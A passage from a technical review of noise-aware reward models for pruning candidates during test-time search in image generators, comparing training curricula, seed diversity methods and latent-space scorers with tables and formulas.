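| 4 | 0.168 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.271 | 0.450 | 0.464 |
| 8 | 0.513 | 0.610 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.659 | 0.689 |
| 13 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.769 |
| 15 | 0.811 | 0.779 | 0.810 |

The pairwise loss is slightly ahead through step 4, where neither ranking is good, and squared error is ahead from step 5 onwards. From step 13, the pairwise loss leaves the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. This is probably because the labels are exact scores from a known model, and the pairwise loss uses only their order. It treats a pair that differs by 0.01 the same as a pair that differs by 1, so part of the training goes to ordering near-ties that hardly matter to a search.

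### From better rankings to higher rewards

A better ranking can improve a search only slightly. In the example from the first section, a search on Flux starts 38 seeds, prunes once after step 6 and keeps 30%, which takes the same compute as finishing 20 seeds. The values below are the expected final reward of the returned image, in standard deviations above the prompt's mean, calculated under the normal model with tau converted to a correlation as before.

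| Search | Expected final reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-20, no pruning | 1.87 |
| Pruning at random | 1.59 |
| Pruning with the original ImageReward | about 2.05 |
| Pruning with NARF | about 2.13 |
| Pruning without errors | 2.14 |

Keeping 11 candidates leaves so much room for ranking errors that the original model already provides most of the benefit. A better early score should help more when a search prunes earlier or keeps fewer candidates.

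Yu and colleagues report larger gains. Because a method can look good at one compute budget and poor at another, TTSnap compares each method with best-of-N by the area under the curve of reward against compute, over a range of budgets. On Flux, pruning with the original reward models gains about 2–3% over best-of-N, while pruning with NARF gains 15–17%. On SDXL, NARF's gain is only 2–7%. These percentages average over budgets, so the gain at any particular budget can be higher or lower.

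The percentages are on a different scale from the table above, but the contrast between 2–3% and 15–17% is much sharper than we would expect under the normal model. One possible explanation is that the original model's mistakes are correlated. If it underrates a whole style early on, it may drop the best candidate along with the similar-looking second- and third-best, whereas under the normal model a good substitute usually survives.

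### More varied candidates

Large flow-matching models tend to produce similar images for the same prompt, even with different seeds. This limits any search, because the best of several near-copies is little better than the rest. Both versions of the paper therefore make the candidates more varied. The TTSnap version uses NegToMe (negative token merging), and the DOG-Trim version uses a related method of its own called Repel.

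Repel works inside the generator while it denoises several candidates for a prompt in parallel. At each of its layers, a generator like Flux represents an image as a grid of vectors called tokens. For each token $o$, Repel finds the most similar token $o^*$ in any of the other images. If their cosine similarity is above 0.7, it moves the token away from its match:

$$o' = (1+\alpha)\,o - \alpha\,o^* = o + \alpha\,(o - o^*).$$

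With $\alpha = 3$, the setting in the paper, Repel makes the difference between the two tokens four times as large. It acts only at noise levels above 0.9, while the layout is forming, because pushing tokens apart later can leave visible artefacts. A larger $\alpha$ spreads the rewards more widely, but too large a value lowers the average image quality. Too strong a setting in NegToMe similarly weakens the match between image and prompt.

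Another experiment in the DOG-Trim version shows why variety matters. Yu and colleagues fixed the compute and varied how much of it went to new seeds and how much to resampling the best candidate so far. Without Repel, the split made almost no difference. With Repel, using more of the compute on new seeds gave higher rewards. On ordinary Flux samples, a larger pool of seeds may therefore help less than one would hope, however well the reward model ranks them.

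Every method in the TTSnap comparison, including best-of-N, uses NegToMe to make the samples more varied, so variety alone can't explain the gap between the methods. But good selection matters more when samples vary more, and the same reward model would probably gain less on samples made without NegToMe. The DOG-Trim version has an ablation that separates the components. All the searches use about as much compute as generating six complete images.

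| Search | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 0.3114 | 22.89 | 1.163 |
| Best competing method | 0.3331 | 23.59 | 1.534 |
| Pruning | 0.3338 | 23.63 | 1.582 |
| Pruning and Repel | 0.3409 | 23.56 | 1.603 |
| Pruning and NARF | 0.3349 | 23.72 | 1.820 |
| All three | 0.3443 | 23.67 | 1.843 |

NARF's contribution depends heavily on the reward model. It increases the gain over a single image by 57% for ImageReward, 12% for PickScore and only 5% for HPS v2.1, so the ImageReward figure should not be quoted as the typical effect of noise-aware training. Repel adds more than six times as much as NARF for HPS v2.1 but slightly lowers the result for PickScore.

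#### An ImageReward gain that is hard to explain

The jump from 1.582 to 1.820 also looks too large for what NARF is meant to do. Pruning can only return an image from its starting pool, which has about 15 seeds with this schedule. The best competing method gains 0.371 over a single image. If that method is best-of-6, as it is for ImageReward in the paper's main comparison, and scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation within a prompt is about 0.29. The best of 15 seeds would then average about 1.67, even if pruning never made a mistake. ImageReward scores also bunch up near the top of their range, so the true average should be lower.

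The HPS v2.1 and PickScore results for pruning with NARF stay below the ceilings calculated in the same way. For ImageReward, the calculated ceiling could be too low. If most seeds for a prompt fail and a rare one scores far higher, going from 6 seeds to 15 helps much more than the normal model predicts. The runs may also have differed in something other than the reward model. The simplest check would be to finish all 15 seeds and record the best score, which gives the ceiling directly.

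The main comparison tests the full method, which combines Repel and NARF. According to the abstract, it achieves about twice the improvement of the best existing method. On ImageReward, the full method scores 1.682, against 1.385 for best-of-6 and 0.994 for a single image, so its gain over a single image is 1.76 times that of best-of-6. The ratio is 1.45 on HPS v2.1 and 1.14 on PickScore. When the search selects candidates by adding up their ranks under all three reward models, the full method and best-of-6 nearly tie on PickScore (23.14 against 23.13), but the full method keeps clear leads on the other two.

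Even with NARF, harsh pruning didn't help. Yu and colleagues varied the fraction kept at each cut and adjusted the number of seeds to hold compute fixed. Keeping 40–60% worked best, and they settled on half.

### Using the fine-tuned model with other generators

Operators who replace a service's generator would like to keep its reward model. In the DOG-Trim version, Yu and colleagues measured how well the reward model they had fine-tuned on Flux images ranks unfinished images from SD3-Medium and SDXL.

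The tick marks in the published table are almost certainly swapped. They should indicate the fine-tuned model, but they appear next to the lower number in every pair. On Flux, the ticked row has a tau of 0.258 after step 7 and the unticked row has 0.410, but the paper's main ablation gives 0.258 for the original model and 0.410 for the fine-tuned one. The other Flux values show the same reversal. The numbers below assume the ticks are swapped.

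| Generator | Tau, step 7 | Tau, step 14 | Tau, step 21 | Recall, step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 0.258 → 0.410 | 0.521 → 0.645 | 0.693 → 0.736 | 0.712 → 0.812 |
| SD3-Medium | 0.253 → 0.351 | 0.535 → 0.576 | 0.708 → 0.721 | 0.637 → 0.739 |
| SDXL | 0.274 → 0.361 | 0.463 → 0.506 | 0.591 → 0.614 | 0.679 → 0.741 |

The model improves the ranking on both unfamiliar generators at every checkpoint. The improvement in tau is about 60% as large as on Flux after step 7, but only about a third as large after step 14. Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fact that all these generators form coarse shapes before fine detail. This fits the early result, because a very blurred picture probably looks much the same whichever generator made it. Later estimates contain more of each generator's own style of detail, so training on Flux helps less.

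SDXL is an informative test because its architecture differs from Flux's. But the transfer experiment measures only rankings, so it doesn't show how much the transferred model would increase the reward from a search on SD3-Medium or SDXL.

### Does a higher reward mean a better image?

In these search experiments, the original ImageReward provides the scores that NARF learns to predict, makes the final choice among the surviving candidates, and scores the returned image. This is a fair test of whether the search finds images that ImageReward scores highly, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer them. The search with three reward models has the same limitation, because the same three models select and judge the images.

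No human study seems to have compared images selected with and without NARF. Guimarães and Perona's human study covers only pruning with an unmodified reward model. They also found that once the ImageReward score is high, raising it further adds little GenEval accuracy. NARF raises the score from 1.582 to 1.820, both above every score in their main comparison, so its gain may also add little accuracy, though it was measured on different prompts and a different generator.

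The labels also carry over every mistake that the original model makes on finished images. In the counting test by Fan and colleagues, even perfect self-distillation would raise ImageReward's early accuracy from 52% only to the 72% it reaches on finished images. It would also reproduce preferences that have nothing to do with the prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which used reward models to train generators that fill in missing parts of images, found that PickScore favours dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. A noise-aware PickScore would learn to favour such images early, and the search would spend more of its compute on them.

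Yu and colleagues show several failures of this kind in the DOG-Trim version. The selected images sometimes have needlessly complex backgrounds or figures with oversized heads. The reward model also handles negation badly, as in the example of a prompt for a metal bed frame with no mattress. Other images wrongly show text from the prompt as a label on an object. Yu and colleagues blame the reward models and suggest that a stronger one might reduce the problem.

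When a generator is trained to maximise a reward, its score can rise while its images get worse. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPS v2 score kept rising during training, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator began to add people who were not in the prompt and drifted towards an anime style. PickScore, used as an independent check, rose with the reward early in that training, then stalled or fell while the reward stayed high.

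The worst of these failures are unlikely in a search that only chooses among about 15 images. Repel makes them somewhat more likely because it also changes the images themselves.

Combining reward models may help. *Follow-Your-Preference++* got its best results by averaging the preferences of several reward models, probably because their separate biases partly cancel out. NARF can work with such a combination because each model can be fine-tuned separately, but if the models share a bias, training on their labels would still pass it on.

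One could test this directly with little effort by running the same search twice from the same seeds, once with the original reward model and once with NARF. People or GenEval's object detector could then judge the results for prompts where the two searches return different images. The model page for DOG-Trim, *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models*, offers the models and configuration under an open licence, so other groups could run this test without repeating the training.

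## Does it help to train from clean images towards noisy ones?

Self-distillation settles what the copied reward model should predict, but not the order in which it sees its training images. Yu and colleagues use a noise curriculum, which starts with nearly clean images and ends with very noisy ones. In the TTSnap version of their paper it works like this:

1. Fine-tune the original reward model on clean estimates from step 15 of 20 and save the weights.
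2. Starting from those weights, fine-tune on the slightly noisier estimates from step 14 and save again.
3. Repeat for each earlier step, down to step 1.

This produces one model per step, and a search loads the ones that match its checkpoints.

One argument for the curriculum is that estimates from neighbouring steps look similar, so the model only has to adapt a little at each stage. The other is that if a single model is trained on all steps at once, the noisy examples dominate the loss, because the final reward is hard to predict from a very noisy image and the errors are large.

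The tau values give a rough idea of how badly they dominate. Under the normal model, the share of the within-prompt variance in reward that a prediction leaves unexplained is

$$1-\rho^2 = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right).$$

For the reward model trained with the curriculum, this figure is 56% after step 5 and 9% after step 15. If training sampled all 15 steps equally, the five noisiest steps would account for about 65% of the squared error and the five cleanest for about 10%.

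### Four ways to train the same reward model

For the TTSnap version, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned ImageReward in four ways, each for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). "Separate" starts every step's model from the original ImageReward. "Uniform" uses a single model for all steps, which receives the noise level through extra layers that rescale its activations. Those layers increase the model's size from 445 to 601 million parameters, so Yu and colleagues also trained the larger model with the curriculum. The table gives tau on the 200 validation prompts.

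| Training | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Step 12 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.099 | 0.271 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.709 | 0.811 |
| Separate | 0.199 | 0.427 | 0.615 | 0.680 | 0.742 | 0.810 |
| Curriculum | 0.251 | 0.464 | 0.629 | 0.689 | 0.742 | 0.810 |
| Uniform, larger model | 0.253 | 0.466 | 0.631 | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Curriculum, larger model | 0.250 | 0.469 | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.760 | 0.833 |

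Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning itself. After step 5, separate training provides about 80% of the curriculum's gain over the original model. The remaining 0.037 in tau is roughly how much the original model's tau rises over a little more than a third of a denoising step around step 5.

The paper gives no error bars. The gap of 0.037 is very unlikely to come from the choice of validation images, since there are 80 for each of 200 prompts. But the training was not repeated, so we don't know how much tau varies between runs. The differences of 0.002 to 0.005 between the last three rows at step 5 are too small to interpret.

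Even if the gap between separate training and the curriculum is real, it may have little to do with order. By the time the curriculum reaches step 5, the model has already trained through ten earlier stages. A model trained separately for step 5 starts from the original ImageReward and sees only images from that step. If it gets as many epochs as one stage of the curriculum, which is the natural reading of "equal epochs", it has had far less training in total. The uniform model, which trains on all the steps in random order, does as well as the curriculum from step 2 to step 10. The improvement at early steps therefore probably comes from the additional training on images from other steps, regardless of their order.

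The curriculum does beat uniform training at late steps. With the larger model, the two are even after step 5, but the curriculum leads by 0.833 to 0.777 after step 15. If the weights come from the end of each stage, this can't be an effect of order either, because step 15 is the first stage. The advantage would then come from having a model dedicated to one noise level. The uniform model uses the same weights for every level, and after step 15 it ranks images worse than ImageReward did before any fine-tuning, as one would expect if noisy examples dominated its training.

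A simpler remedy might be to give noisy examples less weight in the loss, for instance by dividing each squared error by its typical size at that step, but the comparison doesn't include this. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* uses a related loss that assumes more uncertainty at higher noise. A search could also use the uniform model for early checkpoints and the original for late ones.

The larger model improves early rankings only slightly. Under curriculum training, the extra parameters and the noise-level input raise tau by 0.005 after step 5 and by 0.023 after step 15. A lack of network capacity doesn't seem to be why early rankings are poor, at least at this scale.

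### A later ablation with mixed results

The DOG-Trim version tests the curriculum again, with 35 steps and fine-tuned models for steps 7, 14 and 21. It also tests whether it helps to generate the training images with Repel, which makes images for the same prompt more varied. The results after step 7, where the curriculum should help most, are these:

| Training images | Curriculum | Tau | Recall |
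|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0.396 | 0.810 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.368 | 0.818 |
| Made with Repel | No | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| Made with Repel | Yes | 0.410 | 0.812 |

At the earliest checkpoint, the curriculum lowers tau and raises recall with both kinds of training image. After step 14 it raises tau by only 0.002 or 0.003. After step 21 it makes no difference to three decimal places, presumably because the curriculum starts there and the models are the same. The drop in tau at the earliest checkpoint is an exception to Yu and colleagues' statement that the curriculum and Repel bring further improvements.

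Tau and recall can move in opposite directions because tau counts every pair, while recall depends only on where the best candidate is ranked. Suppose the final ranking of five candidates, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E. An early ranking of A, E, D, C, B has six of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so tau is −0.2, yet any pruning rule keeps A. The early ranking B, C, D, E, A has a higher tau of +0.2, but A is the first candidate pruned.

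With ordinary training images, the curriculum puts between two and three more of each prompt's 190 pairs in the wrong order, but ranks the best candidate about a seventh of a place higher. With Repel, it puts less than one more pair in the wrong order and ranks the best candidate about a third of a place higher. The extra mistakes are therefore among the other candidates. Recall is the more relevant measure for a search, but the order of the other candidates also matters, because a search that discards the best candidate has to choose from the rest.

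These shifts may well be noise. The ablation uses only 100 prompts and has no error bars. By a rough calculation, the sampling error is about 0.016 for each tau and 0.02 for each recall. Differences between models tested on the same images are somewhat more precise than the individual scores, so the drop from 0.396 to 0.368 could be real. The drop from 0.417 to 0.410 and both gains in recall could easily be due to chance.

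In the TTSnap version, the curriculum beats separate training by 0.045 at the same fraction of the denoising, after step 4 of 20. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the later curriculum seems to have only three stages, each covering a fifth of the denoising. The shift between stages is then no longer small, and the model reaches the noisiest stage with much less additional training.

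### A curriculum for detecting unsafe images

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a similar curriculum in *FLOWGUARD* to train a detector of sexual, violent and otherwise unsafe images, rather than a reward model. The detector, FlowGuard, checks images during generation so that a service can stop before finishing an unsafe one.

FlowGuard works on the noisy latent, not the clean estimate. A linear map, fitted separately for each generator, turns the latent into a 128-by-128-pixel picture. A filter then removes the high spatial frequencies, where much of the noise is, and an image classifier shared by all generators estimates the probability that the picture is unsafe. As in self-distillation, the training label comes from the finished image and applies to every step of the run. A multimodal model supplied the training labels, and people labelled the test images.

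Training has four stages of four epochs each, drawn from runs of 50 steps:

| Stage | Steps used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 45, 40, 35, 30 |
| 2 | 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 |
| 3 | 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 |
| 4 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 20 |

The training stages overlap and produce a single classifier for all steps, rather than a separate one for each. A small additional loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs at different steps of the same run.

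After step 20 of 50, FlowGuard correctly classifies 86–91% of images from the five generators it was trained on and 74–89% from four others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught, is 0.86–0.90 on the training generators and 0.74–0.88 on the others. For comparison, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67 when half the images are unsafe. On Qwen-Image, one of the four generators not used in training, 71% of the test images are unsafe, so flagging everything would score 0.83, not far below FlowGuard's 0.88. On SDXL, another of the four, FlowGuard misses a third of the unsafe images at this step.

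Yang and colleagues also trained a variant without the curriculum. The full detector's F1 score rises from 0.75 at the noisiest step tested to 0.95 at the cleanest. The variant's score peaks at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and falls to 0.67 by step 49, which is what flagging every image in a balanced set would score. But the variant trained at static noise levels, while the full detector trained on everything from step 20 to step 49. A detector that has never trained on nearly clean images can be expected to do badly on them. To test whether the order matters, the variant would have to train on the same steps in shuffled order.

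One result does support the curriculum. The full detector last trained on step 49 in the first stage and still reaches 0.95 there at the end, so it can still judge clean images after training on noisier ones. Yang and colleagues also admit that training remains sensitive to the order and weighting of the examples, though they don't measure how sensitive.

The results are weak evidence about pruning in any case. Whether an image is unsafe probably depends mostly on the prompt, so the detector can do well by telling prompts apart, which doesn't help with pruning.

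### Training order in other fields

Training on easy examples before hard ones is a much older idea than noise-aware reward models, and controlled tests have often found that it adds little. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on standard datasets and found that random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard. Curricula did help when training time was short or the data were noisy. Both conditions arguably apply to NARF, which trains for only a couple of hours towards a target that is hard to predict from the input.

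*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (Shin and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) includes the control missing from the image experiments. Shin and Alvarez-Melis trained small networks on 12 synthetic tasks and compared an easy-to-hard curriculum with random sampling that showed each difficulty level equally often over the whole run. Average accuracy was similar, but the curriculum did better on the hardest level, where it also beat the reverse order in 92 of 99 settings. This is encouraging for pruning, where the noisy, hard images are the ones that matter. However, the effects were much weaker when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data, and NARF fine-tunes a pretrained model.

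Recent studies of language models found similar results. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard (2026)* found that a curriculum had no consistent advantage over random sampling when fine-tuning on deductive reasoning with a fixed budget. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity (2026)*, easy-to-hard training gave better results on hard problems and hard-to-easy training gave better results on easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis (2026)* reports that random order mostly reached the same peak performance as a curriculum but varied more between epochs, so a curriculum may make training steadier without improving the best model.

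The most favourable evidence comes from training image generators. Kim, Go and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Task Difficulty-based Curriculum for Training Diffusion Models*, found that generators learn to remove noise faster at high noise levels than at low ones. Their curriculum therefore runs from noisy to clean. NARF's runs in the opposite direction because an image that is easy to denoise can still be hard to score. They measured FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). It fell from 30.3 with ordinary training to 23.0 with the curriculum, but only to 27.7 with the same stages reversed. Order mattered, but changing the weight of each noise level in the loss worked about as well, with an FID of 21.9. Combining the curriculum with this reweighting gave 19.4. These generators learned from scratch, which again limits the comparison with a fine-tuned reward model.

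### Is the curriculum worth using?

The evidence for noise-aware fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence for ordering it from clean images to noisy ones. The curriculum is a sensible way to train one model per checkpoint, because each model builds on the training of the previous one. But the TTSnap comparison doesn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the amount of training, and the DOG-Trim ablation doesn't clearly reproduce the benefit.

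The curriculum's benefit to search is also small. In the earlier example of a Flux search that prunes once after step 6, replacing separate training with the curriculum raises tau from 0.517 to 0.544. Under the normal model, this would improve the returned image's expected reward by about 0.01 standard deviations. Someone who wants to avoid storing several reward models would probably lose little by training one on uniformly sampled steps and keeping the original for late checkpoints.

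A proper test would train every model on the same images for the same number of updates and vary only the order (clean to noisy, noisy to clean, or shuffled), running each order with and without a reweighted loss. It would also repeat each run with several random seeds, since the disputed differences are only a few hundredths of tau.

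## Can a reward model score noisy latents directly?

Yu and colleagues' self-distillation method still needs a decoded clean estimate at every checkpoint. A reward model that takes the noisy latent as input needs neither the estimate nor the decoding. Several groups have built such models, mostly to train generators, but few have used one to choose among candidates in a search.

### What a search gains and loses

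In the TTSnap version of their paper, Yu and colleagues identify decoding as the main use of compute in a check and suggest latent scoring as future work. Their figures show how much compute this could save. On Flux, 4,000 TFLOPs is enough for about 64 starting seeds with their best schedule, which has three checkpoints. If the checks before the final one took no compute, it would be enough for about 67. On SDXL, which has a heavier decoder, the number would rise from about 52 to 60. Under the normal model, the best of 60 seeds is only about 0.05 standard deviations better than the best of 52, so this gain alone is a weak reason to give up a good pixel-based reward model.

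Papers on latent scoring often count a second saving from skipping the generator call that produces the clean estimate. Pruning doesn't benefit from this, because the sampler computes the estimate anyway. Methods that branch do benefit, because they have to score several possible next latents before the generator has processed any of them.

The better argument for scoring latents directly is accuracy, because two candidates with nearly identical clean estimates can have latents that lead to different images.

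The main drawback of scoring latents directly is that ImageReward, PickScore and HPS can't take a latent as input, so researchers have to train a new model or adapt an old one. The resulting scorer also works only with generators that share the same latent format. The reward model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on Flux images could improve rankings on SDXL because both generators decode to ordinary pictures, but SDXL's latents would be meaningless to a scorer built for Flux latents. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* adds that latent scoring may give too little weight to flaws that show up only in the pixels.

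### Human preferences with noise added

An early noise-aware reward model stops halfway, in that its training starts from noisy latents but the model still scores decoded estimates. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, call it the step-aware preference model (SPM). They start from PickScore, add layers that take the noise level as input, and train as follows:

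1. Take a pair of finished images from Pick-a-Pic, with the human choice between them.
2. Pick a random noise level and add the same noise to both images.
3. Compute the clean estimate of each noisy image.
4. Train the model to give the estimate of the preferred image the higher score.

The labels therefore come from people rather than from an existing reward model. The method assumes that the preferred image in a pair stays preferable after both images receive the same noise.

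Liang and colleagues built SPM to train generators. At each denoising step, the generator draws four possible next latents from the same starting point, SPM picks the best and the worst, and training makes the best more likely and the worst less likely. Their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5 give some idea of how well different judges work on unfinished images. Training with SPM raised the average PickScore of the generator's images from 20.53 to 21.43, while training with the unmodified PickScore as the judge lowered it to 20.28. A version of SPM without the noise level as input reached 21.19, so most of the benefit came from training SPM on noisy images and only a little from giving it the noise level.

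SPM doesn't work well on the noisiest latents. Liang and colleagues number the noise levels from 0 to 1,000 and treat all candidates at levels above 750, about the first quarter of a run, as tied. When they included those levels, the average PickScore fell to 19.77, well below that of the untrained generator.

#### How SPM compares with NARF

Liang and colleagues don't report how well SPM ranks seeds, but Yu and colleagues compared it on SDXL with NARF, their own fine-tuned PickScore. SPM had the higher tau at noisier steps, but NARF did better at cleaner ones. Yu and colleagues attribute SPM's weakness at cleaner steps to sampling noise levels uniformly in training, as with the uniformly trained ImageReward in the previous section.

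SPM's lead at noisy steps is more interesting because a better ranking would save the most there. Yu and colleagues attribute it to SPM's additional training. Training SPM for SDXL took 29 hours on four A100 GPUs and used more than 580,000 pairs (Yu and colleagues put it at half a million images). NARF took two hours on the same number of GPUs, not counting the time to generate its training images. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tau rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of prompts, up to the full 5,000. More data might therefore close the gap, although the DOG-Trim version made similar gains with half as many images.

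The comparison may also understate how well SPM performs. Both models probably had to match the final PickScore, which only NARF was trained to do. Human labels and a lot of data seem able to make up for training on the wrong kind of noisy image, at least early in generation.

### Diffusion models as judges

A diffusion model already processes noisy latents at every noise level, along with the prompt, so it is a natural starting point for a latent scorer. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2025) reuses parts of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL for its Latent Reward Model (LRM). LRM passes the noisy latent through the generator's network and averages the activations of several layers over the image. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and an encoding of the prompt, multiplied by a learned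 constant. LRM therefore resembles PickScore with a diffusion model in place of the image encoder.

LRM also computes its middle layer's features with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference, using the formula for classifier-free guidance from image generation. With a guidance scale of 7.5, LRM's scores depend more on how well the image matches the prompt, and generators trained with LRM score 48.39% on GenEval, compared with 46.60% when LRM doesn't use guidance.

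#### When noise hides the reason for a preference

Like SPM, LRM learns from Pick-a-Pic pairs with noise added, and Zhang and colleagues found a problem with those labels. Suppose people prefer an image for its fine detail, although it matches the prompt less well. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the other image may then be the better one. Such conflicts are common, according to the paper's preprint (also the source of the LRM figures here), with over 70% of the preferred images scoring lower than the rejected ones on an aesthetic predictor, CLIP similarity, or both.

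Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs in which the preferred image is at least as good on two measures of prompt matching and not much worse on aesthetics. This leaves 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. The filter strongly affects what LRM rewards. The correlation between LRM's score differences and those of the aesthetic predictor is 0.49 with the strictest of three versions, which also requires the preferred image to be at least as good on aesthetics, and −0.12 with the loosest.

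It isn't clear that this filter would help a search. Training a generator step by step requires knowing which latent is better at that step, but a search is meant to find the candidate that will be better when finished, which is what the unfiltered label records. High noise can hide the reason for the preference, which makes the label hard to predict without making it wrong.

#### How accurate is LRM?

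The SDXL version took 52 A100-hours to train, less than half SPM's 116. On held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs, it matched people's choices 67.4% of the time on clean latents and 69.3% after a little noise (level 200 of 1,000), compared with 71.9% for PickScore on the finished pictures. The preprint doesn't report accuracy at the higher noise levels where a search would prune candidates.

There is indirect evidence that LRM works on very noisy latents. With LRM as the judge, training Stable Diffusion v1.5 only on noise levels 750 to 950 raised its average PickScore from 20.56 to 21.54. Using all levels raised it to 21.69, and using only levels 0 to 200 slightly lowered it. LRM helped at the same high noise levels where SPM did harm, so its choices there must be considerably better than random. But these early steps also have the most influence on the image, so even a mediocre judge could do a lot of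 good.

The same experiments show how much the latent format matters. The LRM built on Stable Diffusion v1.5 raised the GenEval score of version 2.1, which uses the same latents, from 48.6% to 56.0%. It lowered the score of SDXL, which uses different latents, from 49.4% to 40.9%.

#### Letting the uncertainty grow with the noise

DiNa-LRM, the model that *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* introduces, handles unpredictable labels by changing the loss instead of the data. It uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its backbone and about 800,000 human comparisons from the dataset behind HPSv3. As with SPM, both images in a pair receive the same noise. The model gives the preferred latent a score $r^+$ and the other $r^-$, and the probability of the human choice is

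$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^+ - r^-}{\sqrt{2\,\sigma_u^2(t)}}\right), \qquad \sigma_u^2(t) = k\,t^2 + \sigma_0^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ stands for human disagreement about finished images, and $k = 2$ sets how fast the uncertainty grows with the noise level $t$.

When two images' scores differ by 0.3, the formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one if the latents are clean, 62% at noise level 0.5, and 57% at 0.9. The loss is $1 - \sqrt{P}$, so noisy pairs also have less influence on training. For a pair with equal scores, the gradient at noise level 0.9 is about 13 times smaller than on clean latents.

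At any one checkpoint, all candidates have the same noise level, so dividing by a larger uncertainty doesn't change their order. The benefit has to come from the shared weights, which noisy examples would otherwise dominate. The curriculum experiments by Yu and colleagues lacked this kind of reweighting. Here it helps modestly, raising average accuracy on four sets of human comparisons from 70.7% with a fixed uncertainty to 71.5%. The gain is larger, from 70.4% to 72.5%, when the model combines its features at three noise levels.

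These figures come from finished images to which the researchers added noise before scoring. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* uses a noise level of 0.4 by default, because accuracy is highest between 0.3 and 0.7 and lower at both 0 and 0.8. LRM also did better with a little noise than with none. Diffusion models apparently produce their most useful features at moderate noise.

That is a problem for early pruning, because a default Flux run is still at a noise level of about 0.9 after a quarter of its steps. On the four test sets, DiNa-LRM is more accurate than PickScore (69.5%) and much more accurate than the SDXL version of LRM (61.7%), but less accurate than HPSv3 (74.8%). Training took one pass through the data on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

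### Joining a generator to an existing reward model

SPM, LRM and DiNa-LRM all need hundreds of thousands of human comparisons, or at least a large filtered subset of them. StitchVM, the method in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, needs no human comparisons. It joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy latents, to the later layers of a reward model, which already contain most of what is needed to judge a picture.

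The difficulty is finding layers that fit together. Let $u_i(z_t)$ be the diffusion model's activations at layer $i$ for a noisy latent, and $h_j(x_0)$ the activations that the reward model would pass to layer $j$ for the clean image. For each candidate pair of layers, the method finds the matrix $W$ that best converts one into the other:

$$W_{ij} = \arg\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W u_i(z_t) - h_j(x_0) \big\|^2.$$

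This is ordinary linear regression, so it has an exact solution and needs no training. The search uses 200 images at random noise levels and picks the pair of layers with the smallest error. It considers only early layers of the reward model, so most of that model is kept.

A small network then replaces $W$. It starts as the same linear map and can learn corrections to it. The last stage trains this network and the remaining reward-model layers on unlabelled images, with the diffusion layers frozen. Each image receives random noise, and the target is the original reward model's score for the clean version. The loss is squared error, as with NARF, but the latents come from noised images rather than the generator's own runs.

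For HPS v2 and CLIP on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the whole procedure takes about 10 hours on one GH200 GPU at 512 × 512 pixels, including less than an hour to choose the layers. At 1024 × 1024, it takes 24 to 32 hours.

#### Accuracy on noisy latents

The paper's most detailed figures are for larger reward models that include a language model. Training these models only teaches the stitched layers to reproduce the visual features of the clean image, and leaves the language model unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent at several noise levels. In the first two rows, accuracy means agreement with human choices between images.

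| Reward model and test | Original, clean image | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, HPDv2 pairs | 85.5 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| HPSv3, ImageReward pairs | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| UnifiedReward-9B, VL-RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 |

The stitched HPSv3 is almost as accurate as the original up to a noise level of 0.5. At 0.9, it keeps about 73% of the original's margin over random guessing on the HPDv2 pairs and 55% on the ImageReward pairs. UnifiedReward loses less, but its test is to choose the better of two written answers about an image, and a language model can probably reject some bad answers without a clear view of the image.

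Stitching the reward model onto the diffusion layers is important, because a version stitched onto the image decoder's layers collapsed at high noise. Although the stitched HPS v2 learned only from unlabelled images, it was more accurate than DiNa-LRM on both sets of human comparisons.

StitchVM's figures are the most complete of any latent scorer discussed here, but they don't measure how well it would choose which candidates to prune. The test latents are finished images with noise added, so the scorer only has to recognise an image through the noise. In a seed search the image isn't finished, so the scorer has to predict what the generator will make. The test's image pairs may also be easier to judge than a search's candidates, which all come from one generator and are often similar. Nobody seems to have measured StitchVM's rank agreement among seeds for the same prompt.

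### Which of these models have ranked candidates in a search?

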